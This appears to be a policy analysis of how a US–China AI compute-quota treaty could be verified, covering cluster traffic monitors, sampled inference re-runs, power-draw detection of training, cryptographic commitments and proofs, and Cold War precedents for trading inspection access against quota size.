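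2. A splitter gives the host the same outgoing signal. The host calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the device sent nothing else.
3. The host keeps the original data and a record of what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host brings the matching data into a sealed room inside its own facility.
5. One computer that the host trusts and another that the inspector trusts both check the data against the hashes and repeat the calculation.
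6. If the two computers agree, the room releases a short verdict. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and the two sides investigate.

Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters and one-way optical links, which either side can take away and examine. The host can also see everything that leaves. This comes close to the demonstrable control that Vaynman wanted from monitoring tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the monitor itself and describes its output as raw evidence that inspectors would still need to analyse.

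The design only works if guards, cameras or sensors watch the building's perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters, because a hidden cable could bypass the monitor. Inspectors would therefore know where the data centre is and roughly how big it is. A failed match could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that altered one bit of memory, so the two governments would need an agreed way to tell these apart before anyone made an accusation.

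### How to re-run a sample

Repeating an AI model's calculation on a different chip can give slightly different results because of rounding. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to compare results despite this. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is, and on one common setting it always chooses the most likely. A checker with the same model can repeat the calculation at each point and see whether it gives the same token.

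The checker needs to re-run only a small sample of answers. If an operator lied about 1 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the operator had produced a million answers or a billion. *DiFR* puts the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so checking 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost roughly a dollar.

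The checker needs the model's weights, which an American company would not give to a Chinese inspector, so the working draft puts the check in a sealed room. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses almost the same method to help a company protect its own weights from theft. The company records each request and answer, along with the model version and random seed, and an isolated server re-runs some of the requests to detect signs that a thief is smuggling the weights out. Companies might therefore want part of the equipment for their own security, which would make inspectors' use of it less of an imposition.

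Re-running recorded work can catch false entries but not work the operator left out of the record. To verify a cap on training runs or total computation, inspectors also need evidence of how busy the chips were.

### What a power meter can detect

Training a large model makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Answering users' requests produces no such steady rhythm.

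Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the building's power supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated five-minute recordings of data centres mainly training a model and of others mainly answering requests. Their software looks for a rhythm that may drift as machines slow down or heat up. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected 96 to 100 per cent of undisguised training runs. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent of the steadiest runs but only 23 per cent of those whose rhythm drifted substantially.

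The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Even against the best disguise tested, the software caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, that disguise raised the compute needed to train a model by 93 to 267 per cent.

These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations rather than a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. The same paper cites an experiment on real hardware in which a much faster sensor, clamped to a chip's power cables, distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. But sensors so close to the chips would be harder to install across a large site and might reveal more to the inspector than the host wants.

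Measuring the amount of calculation is harder than detecting training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden calculation only weakly, but that re-running declared work and adding other checks could cap it at about 6 per cent of a machine's capacity. If the same share of a 2 million H100-equivalent quota could be hidden, it would equal the full output of 120,000 H100s.

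### Neutral data centres and cryptographic proofs

Some rules require an inspector to test the model itself, for instance to see whether it can help make a weapon. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both states build, guard and monitor. While a developer works, its own data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and model. The developer later encrypts this material and sends it to the neutral site. Computers there confirm that it matches the commitments, run the inspector's tests and release only the results. The inspector can keep the tests secret too, so the developer cannot prepare for them.

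Such a building might hold both countries' most valuable models, so a single breach could be disastrous. Harack and colleagues leave the design of a site that could keep data safe from everyone to further research. In the working draft's more cautious design, confidential data does not leave the host's facility, even in encrypted form. This would limit the damage from a breach, but both states would need secure rooms in many buildings.

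Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for such a room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. An operator could commit to a model, use it to answer a request and attach a proof that the answer came from that model. The inspector could check the proof remotely on an ordinary computer.

The main obstacle is that proving a calculation usually takes far more work than doing it, and large models do an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tries to reduce this burden by checking paths through the model's network of artificial neurons. But even a proof that required little computation would only establish a minimum amount of work done by the chips, whereas a quota sets a maximum. An operator could prove that its chips had answered a million requests without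 proving that they had answered no others.

### How ready are the tools?

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might design and install some devices outside the chips within months, but many questions remained about the cost and difficulty of monitoring networks at scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found a plausible answer to every technical problem it identified, but expected that cheats could get around both the chip-based and the external tools until researchers made substantial progress.

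*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots that have since begun. Amodo is building a system that combines network monitors with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team has the job of finding ways around the system. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The article describes both designs but gives no results. Because Amodo develops this technology, its confidence is weaker evidence than a published test would be.

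Some components are much further along than the complete systems. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network monitors, though not in buildings owned by a hostile government. Companies can use DiFR today to spot-check their own models. The working draft sets a target for the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do.

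The industry's interest in verification has grown. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their request shows demand for verification in the United States, but not whether Beijing would accept the same equipment.

### How much leaks out?

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for attaching proofs to the answers of commercial AI services, lists what an observer would learn. This includes what customers already see, such as the answer, its timing and the length of the model's hidden reasoning. It also includes some public facts, such as when the company updates the model, an upper limit on the model's size and when the service is down. The design deliberately leaves out any running total of requests, which protects the company's secrets, but an inspector checking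 a compute quota would need that total.

Deliberate faults can also leak information. In the sealed room described in the working draft, a dishonest inspector could rig their computer to give a wrong answer. The two computers would then disagree and no verdict would leave the room, which would itself give the inspector one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The draft therefore suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

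Suppose the states allow an inspector ten yes-or-no answers a year, each revealing at most one bit. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it this way would take 800 billion years. But a chip count of up to 2 million fits into 21 bits, which the inspector could extract in just over two years. A limit that protects a model's weights almost perfectly may therefore hardly protect a chip count.

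Stored records may become more revealing over time. The working draft treats this as an advantage, because inspectors could re-examine old evidence with better software and a cheat would have to anticipate future detection methods. A host might see the danger Daley describes, that a rival could learn more from old data than either side expected.

### Does a quota require an exact count?

Strictly, an inspector only needs to know that the total is no higher than the ceiling. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) suggests how a state might prove this without revealing the number. It describes a system in which each warhead has a secret record called a passport. Whenever the warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner sends the rival a cryptographic commitment to the new entry, with a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. The rival cannot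 tell which commitments concern the same warhead, so by default it does not even learn how many warheads there are.

At agreed intervals, the rival can pick commitments and demand certain details, such as a location. Over time, these details reveal parts of some warheads' histories. Washington and Moscow distrust each other's hash functions, so the system combines an American one with a Russian one, and a forger would have to break both. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

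The rules Perry and Zhukov list govern individual warheads, but a similar proof could show that all the chips in a state's records add up to no more than its quota. This would be valuable to a follower with far fewer chips than its rival believed. If it had 1 million H100-equivalents and a quota of 2 million, it could prove its compliance without revealing how few chips it had.

A follower that had filled its quota would gain almost no secrecy by proving only that its total was "at most 2 million", because the true figure would be close to that and its rival would expect it to use the whole allowance. A quota that restrains a state therefore leaves it little secrecy about its declared total, however good the cryptography. States could set higher ceilings to preserve some doubt, but those would restrain them less.

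A proof is also only as reliable as the records behind it. The United States and Russia already keep central databases of their warheads, and neither can falsify its own without the risk of losing track of a weapon. Chips, however, belong to many private companies, and a government could tolerate losing track of a few thousand, so inspectors would have to visit data centres and compare the chips with the records.

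Those visits would tend to reveal the total. Suppose the follower has 100 declared data centres, and inspectors count the chips at 20 chosen at random. If the standard deviation of the sites' sizes is half the average, the inspectors could estimate the national total to within about 20 per cent. The follower could add empty entries to its list to disguise the number of real sites, but the sample would show roughly what share of the entries were empty. Inspectors from a neutral body could report only whether each site matched its record, but Iraq's experience gives a weaker state good reason to doubt that they would keep their other findings from its rival.

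### A sealed map of data centres

Locations are easier to protect than totals. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a method designed for North Korea, which had reason to fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would be used to target them. The state declares every site at the start but reveals them one at a time.

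In one scheme, a state divides a map of its country into 151,200 cells, each about a mile across. It makes a cryptographic commitment to the contents of every cell, including the empty ones. It hashes these commitments together in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single string remains. The state gives its rival only this string, and can't change any part of the declaration later without the string no longer matching. To open one cell, the state shows its contents and the 18 other hashes needed to recalculate the string. The rival learns nothing about the other cells. Covering China with cells of the same size would take roughly 8 million of them, but opening one would still require only about 24 hashes.

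Inspectors can gain confidence in a state's declaration without learning the location of every site. Suppose a state has 100 sites and has understated the chips at ten of them. If inspectors visit 20 at random, they have a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten, and the other 80 locations stay secret. If the state has understated only one site, the chance falls to 20 per cent. The host might also insist on choosing the order of visits, starting with sites its rival already knows about. Philippe and colleagues accept that this would give inspectors less confidence than a random choice.

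The sealed map would also help when a rival suspects an undeclared site. The rival names the coordinates, and the host opens that cell of the map. If the cell shows a declared site, inspectors can visit it later. If the cell is empty, they carry out a special inspection. Leaving out a site would be risky because the host must fix its declaration before it knows which places its rival will ask about.

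But the rival must already suspect a particular place, because a committed list can prove that a site is on it but not that the list is complete. The treaty would also have to limit the number of questions, since a rival could reconstruct the map by asking about every cell.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory. This would leave inspectors less territory to search, but China would have to reveal how many chips its factories make.

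Other methods could protect particular secrets during visits. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors attach their own tags to the items they count. Inspectors who tagged chips this way would not need to record the manufacturer's serial numbers, which could lead investigators to smugglers. But they would still have to identify each chip's model to calculate its H100-equivalents, so China would find it hard to explain a recent Nvidia chip that Washington had never allowed into the country.

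For military computing, Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors could check and seal a container, and the armed forces could then move it to a secret location. The inspectors would know how many chips were inside but not where they were. Harack and colleagues also advise governments not to put AI facilities next to other sensitive equipment, so that inspections reveal less.

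### Which country's secrets do the tools protect?

If a quota limits training runs or total computation, the verification tools probably favour the United States. Sealed rooms and proofs could protect American companies' weights and training methods, while China would still have to reveal most of what it wanted to hide about its capacity. China would also benefit, because this protection would make it easier for Washington to admit Chinese monitors. Without those monitors, China could not check how the United States was using its much larger stock of chips.

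If the quota capped how many chips each state holds, tools for protecting software would make little difference. The most useful methods would be sealed maps, inspectors' own tags and perhaps mobile containers. These would mainly help China, by making it harder for an attacker to plan strikes on Chinese sites and for investigators to trace smuggled chips. But if Beijing mainly wants to keep Washington unsure how much compute China has, no known method can do that under a quota tight enough to matter.

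## How could inspection rights be traded against quota size?

A state could in principle earn a larger compute quota by admitting more inspectors, because a rival that worries less about hidden chips can accept more declared ones. The two sides would have to agree on what a given amount of access is worth. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle a similar question in 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven.

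### Three inspections or seven

The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the dispute, explains the American position. The United States could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans from outside the Soviet Union, but believed Moscow could conceal underground tests smaller than five kilotons. Seismometer readings did not always distinguish such an explosion from an earthquake. The proposed treaty would therefore have let each side send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor a fixed number of times a year.

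The positions below come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, State Department records and President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

| Date | Inspections a year Moscow would accept | Inspections a year Washington wanted |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
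| July 1963 | None | Dropped the demand |

Washington tied the number of inspections to its chance of catching a secret test, though the evidence did not require seven. The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Moscow treated inspections as a political concession. Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three visits only to reach an agreement. He regarded any more as spying.

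The value of a given number of inspections also depended on how many tremors were suspicious and where inspectors could go. Suppose the Soviet Union had 14 suspicious tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test. Seven inspections would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the right site, five would have 36 per cent and three would have 21 per cent. If better seismometers showed that eight of the tremors were earthquakes, three inspections would be enough for a 50 per cent chance. Kennedy therefore wanted unmanned seismic stations in the most active Soviet earthquake zones, but the three sites that Khrushchev offered were outside them. Khrushchev also wanted to restrict inspections to earthquake zones, but Kennedy objected that a tremor anywhere else would be especially suspicious.

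The governments could not easily compromise on five inspections because they had not agreed on what an inspection was. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described the impasse in a joint letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Moscow wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would follow easily. Washington and London did not think they could settle the number until they knew how the inspections would work. Each side also feared conceding on the number without getting a treaty in return.

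A misunderstanding had made further concessions harder. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said Washington might accept two to four inspections. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. In Moscow's view, an offer of two or three had already met the American request, so moving to five would have meant conceding twice.

Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly. Their letter gave no figure, but *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, put the offer at about 30 inspections over seven years. That averages just over four a year, close to Moscow's number, but Washington could have used ten in a suspicious year. With 14 tremors, ten inspections would have a 71 per cent chance of reaching the right one. But an inspector who uses up the quota early has no inspections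 left for later years.

On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British negotiators replied that they would accept a test ban without inspections in the three environments they could monitor from outside: the atmosphere, space and the oceans. The three governments initialled that treaty ten days later. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) ranks it as the Cold War rivals' first important formal agreement to limit arms. Underground testing remained legal because the negotiators had been unable to agree on terms for the inspections needed to check it.

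### What access is worth in chips

The model of the bargaining range gives a rough price for access to a rival's data centres. The leader accepts a deal only if its quota is at least r<sub>min</sub> times everything the follower might have, including hidden chips. Rearranging that condition gives the largest quota it can allow the follower:

Q<sub>F</sub> ≤ Q<sub>L</sub>/r<sub>min</sub> − h<sub>F</sub>

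Suppose the leader has a quota of 75 units, each equal to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and insists on a ratio of at least 3 to 1. It can tolerate a follower with 25 units in total. If the follower could hide 5 units, its quota can be at most 20. If inspections cut the amount it could hide to 2.5, its quota can rise to 22.5. The follower's quota can rise by one unit for each unit it can no longer hide.

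This exchange favours an honest follower, which would have 22.5 units with the extra inspections and 20 without them. A follower that hid as much as it could would have 25 either way. The exchange also gives a cheat a way to reform, since a follower with 5 hidden units could declare half of them under its new quota and keep the same total at less risk.

The same reasoning applies to the leader, because the follower accepts a deal only if Q<sub>L</sub> ≤ r<sub>max</sub>Q<sub>F</sub> − h<sub>L</sub>. With a follower's quota of 20 and a maximum ratio of 5 to 1, a leader that could hide 20 units can have a quota of up to 80. If it opens its data centres enough to cut the amount it could hide to 10, its quota can rise to 90. It could instead keep its quota at 75 and ask the follower to take a smaller quota in return for the openness, since the lowest quota the follower would accept would fall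 from 19 to 17.

The number of inspections needed for each extra chip of quota varies, even though the exchange rate in chips is constant. Suppose the follower hides chips in ordinary-looking buildings, with 10,000 H100-equivalents in each, and inspectors visit suspicious buildings at random. The leader stops worrying about a hidden stock once the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the buildings that hold it.

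| Largest stock the follower could hide | Number of hidden buildings | Share of suspicious buildings inspectors must visit | Follower's quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 50 | 6% | 20 units |
| 2.5 units | 25 | 11% | 22.5 units |
| 1 unit | 10 | 26% | 24 units |
| 0.5 units | 5 | 45% | 24.5 units |

The first 2.5 extra units of quota require inspectors to visit about 5 per cent more of the buildings, but the last half unit requires another 19 per cent. A follower that dislikes inspection would therefore probably trade some, but not all, of this access for extra quota.

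How much inspection access China would trade also depends on what extra quota is worth to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips to fill 2.5 units of quota would cost roughly $8 billion. But a quota is only permission to own chips. If China could not make or buy enough to fill a quota of 20 units, raising it to 22.5 would give China nothing. Washington would have to offer the chips as well, much as nuclear suppliers offered India fuel and reactors.

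The inequality gives the most the leader could concede, but the leader might also accept the inspections, leave the follower's quota at 20 and enjoy the extra security. To prevent this, a treaty could set in advance how much the follower's quota would rise in exchange for inspections. The increase would have to depend on things both sides can observe, such as the number of visits, the inspectors' right to choose the sites and the time they must wait at the gate. It could not depend on h<sub>F</sub>, because the leader's intelligence agencies estimate that number and would have a reason to say that inspections had taught them little.

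Both sides could first test how much a given kind of inspection finds. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The tests wouldn't settle how much risk a government should accept, but they might prevent another dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections when nobody has agreed how much either number would detect.

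### Wiesner's curve

In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the White House on science, proposed that each superpower keep a limited number of well-protected missiles, enough to retaliate after a surprise attack. The main danger would be a hidden force large enough to destroy those missiles. Wiesner concluded that "the better the inspection the smaller the deterrent force required".

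In one of Wiesner's examples, each side has 200 missiles in concrete shelters. An attacker would need 1,000 missiles, accurate to about a mile, to have a 90 per cent chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. It would therefore have to hide at least 800, and Wiesner thought that even a modest inspection system would detect a build-up that large. If each side had only 20 missiles and the attacker again needed five for each target, it would have to hide only 80, so inspectors would have to look much harder.

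Compute quotas follow a similar curve if the amount each state could hide stays the same. In the earlier example, halving the follower's quota from 20 units to 10 ruled out a deal, because the leader would demand at least 45 units for itself and the follower would allow it at most 30. A deal would become possible again if inspections halved what each state could hide, to 2.5 units for the follower and 10 for the leader. The leader would then need at least 37.5 units and the follower would allow up to 40. In the example with hidden buildings, halving what the follower could hide would require inspectors to visit almost twice as many sites.

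States could therefore use better inspection in two ways. They could keep the leader's quota at 75 and raise the follower's to 22.5, or they could halve both quotas. A follower that wants more compute would prefer the first, and governments that want to slow AI development would prefer the second, so states could agree on every detail of the inspections and still disagree about the quotas.

Wiesner expected inspection to become easier to accept as disarmament advanced, because countries with few weapons would have few military secrets to protect. This reasoning is less convincing for compute, because a company with half as many chips would still want to protect its training methods. It might guard them more closely if better methods were the main way left to improve its models.

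### Writing the trade into a treaty

A treaty could offer each state a menu of packages, such as a quota of 20 units with light inspection or 24 with much heavier inspection. If the estimates behind the menu were right, the leader would face a possible total of 25 units, including hidden compute, whichever package the follower chose. The follower would gain from having the choice because it knows best what its secrets are worth. Its choice would also reveal something about those secrets, even if inspectors never saw them.

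A menu could fail if the follower chose heavy inspection, bought the extra chips and then started obstructing visits. The treaty could automatically lower the quota again, but the chips would already be in the country. The parties would need a response between ignoring the obstruction and letting the treaty collapse. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or suspended access to each other's markets.

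Alternatively, quotas could rise over several years as inspectors gained more access. The states would then avoid having to choose whether limits or inspection came first, a question that divided the superpowers from the start of the nuclear age. SIPRI's 1985 book on verification recounts how the United States proposed in June 1946 to give up its nuclear weapons in stages as an international control system took effect. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed to ban the weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. Washington thought promises were empty without controls, while Moscow regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. By 1961 the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin was willing to let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons but opposed "the establishment of control over armaments" that a country kept. Under a compute quota set above existing holdings, neither state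 would have to give up any chips, so Zorin's rule would allow no inspections.

Wiesner's plan tried to satisfy both sides by opening territory in step with weapons reductions. It drew on an idea from the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn, who proposed that inspectors at first search only part of each country, chosen unpredictably. Suppose a follower divided its territory into ten equal zones and inspectors thoroughly searched two each year. If it had spread 50 hidden buildings evenly, about ten would be in the two zones searched in the first year. If it had put them all in one zone, inspectors would have only a 20 per cent chance of finding them that year. The follower would keep four-fifths of its territory closed for the year, but it might move chips out of a zone before the search began. Inspectors would need to seal the chosen zone quickly or track the chips by serial number.

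Phased access could also stall. A follower might accept the light inspections and a modest increase in quota, then refuse to go further, as some countries without nuclear weapons refused the Additional Protocol. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly when governments are willing. For compute, the states would do best to agree on the full schedule of access and quotas at the start. Wiesner thought that agreeing on the end point would also make the early steps easier to negotiate, because neither side would have to treat a temporary disadvantage as permanent.

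Inspection rights need not be equal. If a visit to either country reduced hidden compute by the same amount, inspections would be more useful in the follower's data centres, because each unit the follower could hide narrows the bargaining range three times as much as a unit the leader could hide. The follower could accept more inspections in exchange for a larger quota. But a larger country may have much more compute to hide, and a follower that had already accepted fewer chips might also refuse more inspectors.

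Equal inspection rights can also have unequal effects. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could freely photograph each other's territory. SIPRI's book explains that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked good information about their locations. The flights could have reduced the fear of surprise attack on both sides, but they would also have given the United States the targeting information it lacked. For compute, a fair exchange might therefore require the leading state to open more of its data centres or accept limits on how it could use what it learned.

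With a safety margin, inspectors need less access. *Verifying Deep Reductions In Nuclear Forces* (1999) recommends designing the remaining forces so that undetected cheating would not upset deterrence, and making verification good enough to catch larger-scale cheating. In the quota example, a leader that trusted the follower completely would need only 60 units to keep a ratio of 3 to 1 over the follower's 20. A quota of 75 gives the leader a margin of 15, enough to keep that ratio if the follower hides 5 units. The follower keeps its secrets and the leader gets more chips. If the follower is honest, however, the real ratio is 3.75 to 1, so its secrecy leaves it further behind even though it has hidden nothing.

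The leader could keep its extra 15 units switched off in sealed storage, with the right to use them if the follower cheated. The follower would then face a ratio of 3 to 1 in normal times. Wiesner suggested something similar for surplus weapons, which governments could leave in supervised depots and reclaim if later stages of disarmament failed. A reserve would help the leader only after it discovered the cheating, and stored chips become obsolete. The follower would also need to inspect the storage site often, since the leader could turn the chips on much faster than it could build new ones.

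Finally, the two states could agree only to limits that they could monitor from outside, as the superpowers did in the 1963 test ban. Suppose that without inspections the follower could hide 8 units and the leader 20. A quota of 20 for the follower would then be impossible, but quotas of 90 for the leader and 22 for the follower would just satisfy both sides. Neither state would have to admit inspectors, which would suit the one with more to hide, but both could go on expanding for longer. Such loose limits would also leave almost no margin for error. If the leader decided that the follower could hide 9 units instead of 8, it would no longer accept the deal. The states could instead restrict only data centres large enough for satellites to find, but companies would then have a reason to build many smaller ones, just as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground.

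### What existing proposals charge for secrecy

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published the most detailed draft AI treaty so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts training runs instead of giving each country a share of the world's chips.

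| Size of training run, in operations | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | Free |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |

These are strict limits. The draft estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the coalition would forbid new runs on that scale. It would also require every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 per cent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 18 days but take almost five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The chip limit is therefore the main barrier to forbidden training in unmonitored buildings.

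At this end of Wiesner's curve, inspection has to be very intrusive. Inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips, supported by challenge inspections, whistleblowers and monitoring of electricity use. The draft acknowledges that its plan would give up the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be far more dangerous. A government that disagreed would have much less reason to accept the same access.

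The draft comes closest to tying a state's usable compute to its openness in its rules for chips that inspectors cannot verify. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, operators would have to switch these chips off, and inspectors would continuously check that they stayed off. A state that refused to show what 200,000 chips were doing would lose the use of all of them. It would still have to reveal the chips' number and location, so it could keep its software secret this way but not its computing capacity.

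The draft also argues that better monitoring technology, by giving finer control over what chips do, "permits greater use of AI chips for safe applications" with fewer inspections. A state could therefore gain useful compute by installing monitoring devices, though the draft treats this as a technical improvement for everyone, not as a bargain between a leading state and a trailing one.

Other proposals also treat access mainly as a condition of the agreement. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only two include caps on chip production. None of the policies it lists would give a state a larger allowance in return for more access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres and question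 them about their work. Governments could then enforce various limits on AI development, but the amount of access would not vary with the size of those limits.

Refusing to let states accept a smaller quota to avoid inspection is understandable if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, since an uninspected state might secretly build the system the treaty forbids. It makes less sense if the quota is meant to preserve a balance between rivals. Such a quota can still work if some compute is hidden, so its designers have more reason to let states choose between secrecy and chips.

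### Would a state sell its secrecy?

A state may value its secrecy more than any realistic increase in its quota. Khrushchev eventually refused all inspections, and the Western governments could not offer him more permitted tests in return because the treaty was supposed to ban all tests. The parties to a compute treaty could offer a larger quota, but Coe and Vaynman's ceiling on openness would still apply. If inspections would make a successful attack much easier, a few hundred thousand extra chips would be poor compensation.

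The follower might still accept some inspections in exchange for a larger quota while keeping its most valuable secrets. A treaty could open commercial data centres to inspectors and leave certain military sites closed, but count each chip declared at a closed site twice. If the follower declared 100,000 H100-equivalents at military sites, they would use up 200,000 of its quota. This would protect the leader as long as those sites held no more than twice the declared amount. Counting the chips twice would also discourage the follower from calling ordinary data centres military, but it would not stop a government willing to understate its chips by more than a factor of two.

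Disclosure is also hard to reverse. A leader that left the treaty could stop recognising the follower's larger quota, but it would still know where the follower's data centres are. Suppose opening all its sites harms the follower as much as losing 5 units of compute for a year, and in return it gets 2.5 extra units a year. The agreement would have to last two years for the follower to break even. If it collapsed after one, the follower's net loss would be equivalent to 2.5 units for a year. If the follower had opened only a fifth of its sites in return for a fifth of the extra quota, its net loss would be only 0.5 units.

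This objection overstates how easily a leader could take back quota. The follower would keep any chips it had bought under the larger limit, which would remain useful for several years. Some of the information it had disclosed would lose value over a similar period, since a count of its current chips is a poor guide to its capacity once it has replaced them. The location of a large data centre and the layout of its power supply would stay useful to an attacker for much longer. A follower would therefore do better to trade chip counts early and the details of its buildings late, if at all.

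Choosing light inspection might also look like an admission of guilt. Suppose the follower has a 20 per cent chance of planning to cheat, and any state planning to cheat would choose the lightest inspection. If half of honest states would also choose it to protect other secrets, the choice raises the estimated probability that the follower plans to cheat to 33 per cent. If only a tenth of honest states would choose it, the estimate rises to 71 per cent. American officials made a similar inference about Iraq, whose government had other reasons to fear inspectors.

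A well-designed menu gives the leader less reason to react if the follower chooses light inspection, because the smaller quota already allows for the chips the follower might hide. In the example, the follower could have 25 units under either light or heavy inspection. But if the leader became much more suspicious, it might revise its estimate of what the follower could hide, or doubt that the follower meant to keep any part of the agreement. The treaty could reduce this problem by starting both states at the same light level of inspection and letting them earn more quota later, so that neither would have to explain why it had refused heavier inspection at the start.

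The leader might also design the menu to embarrass its rival. SIPRI's book describes the Cold War practice of "onus-shifting", in which governments made proposals they expected the other side to reject. It cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT I, who wrote that President Nixon had told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. Washington could similarly offer Beijing a generous quota in return for access that no Chinese government would grant, then present the refusal as proof of hidden chips. Beijing could test whether the offer was sincere by asking for the same access to American data centres.
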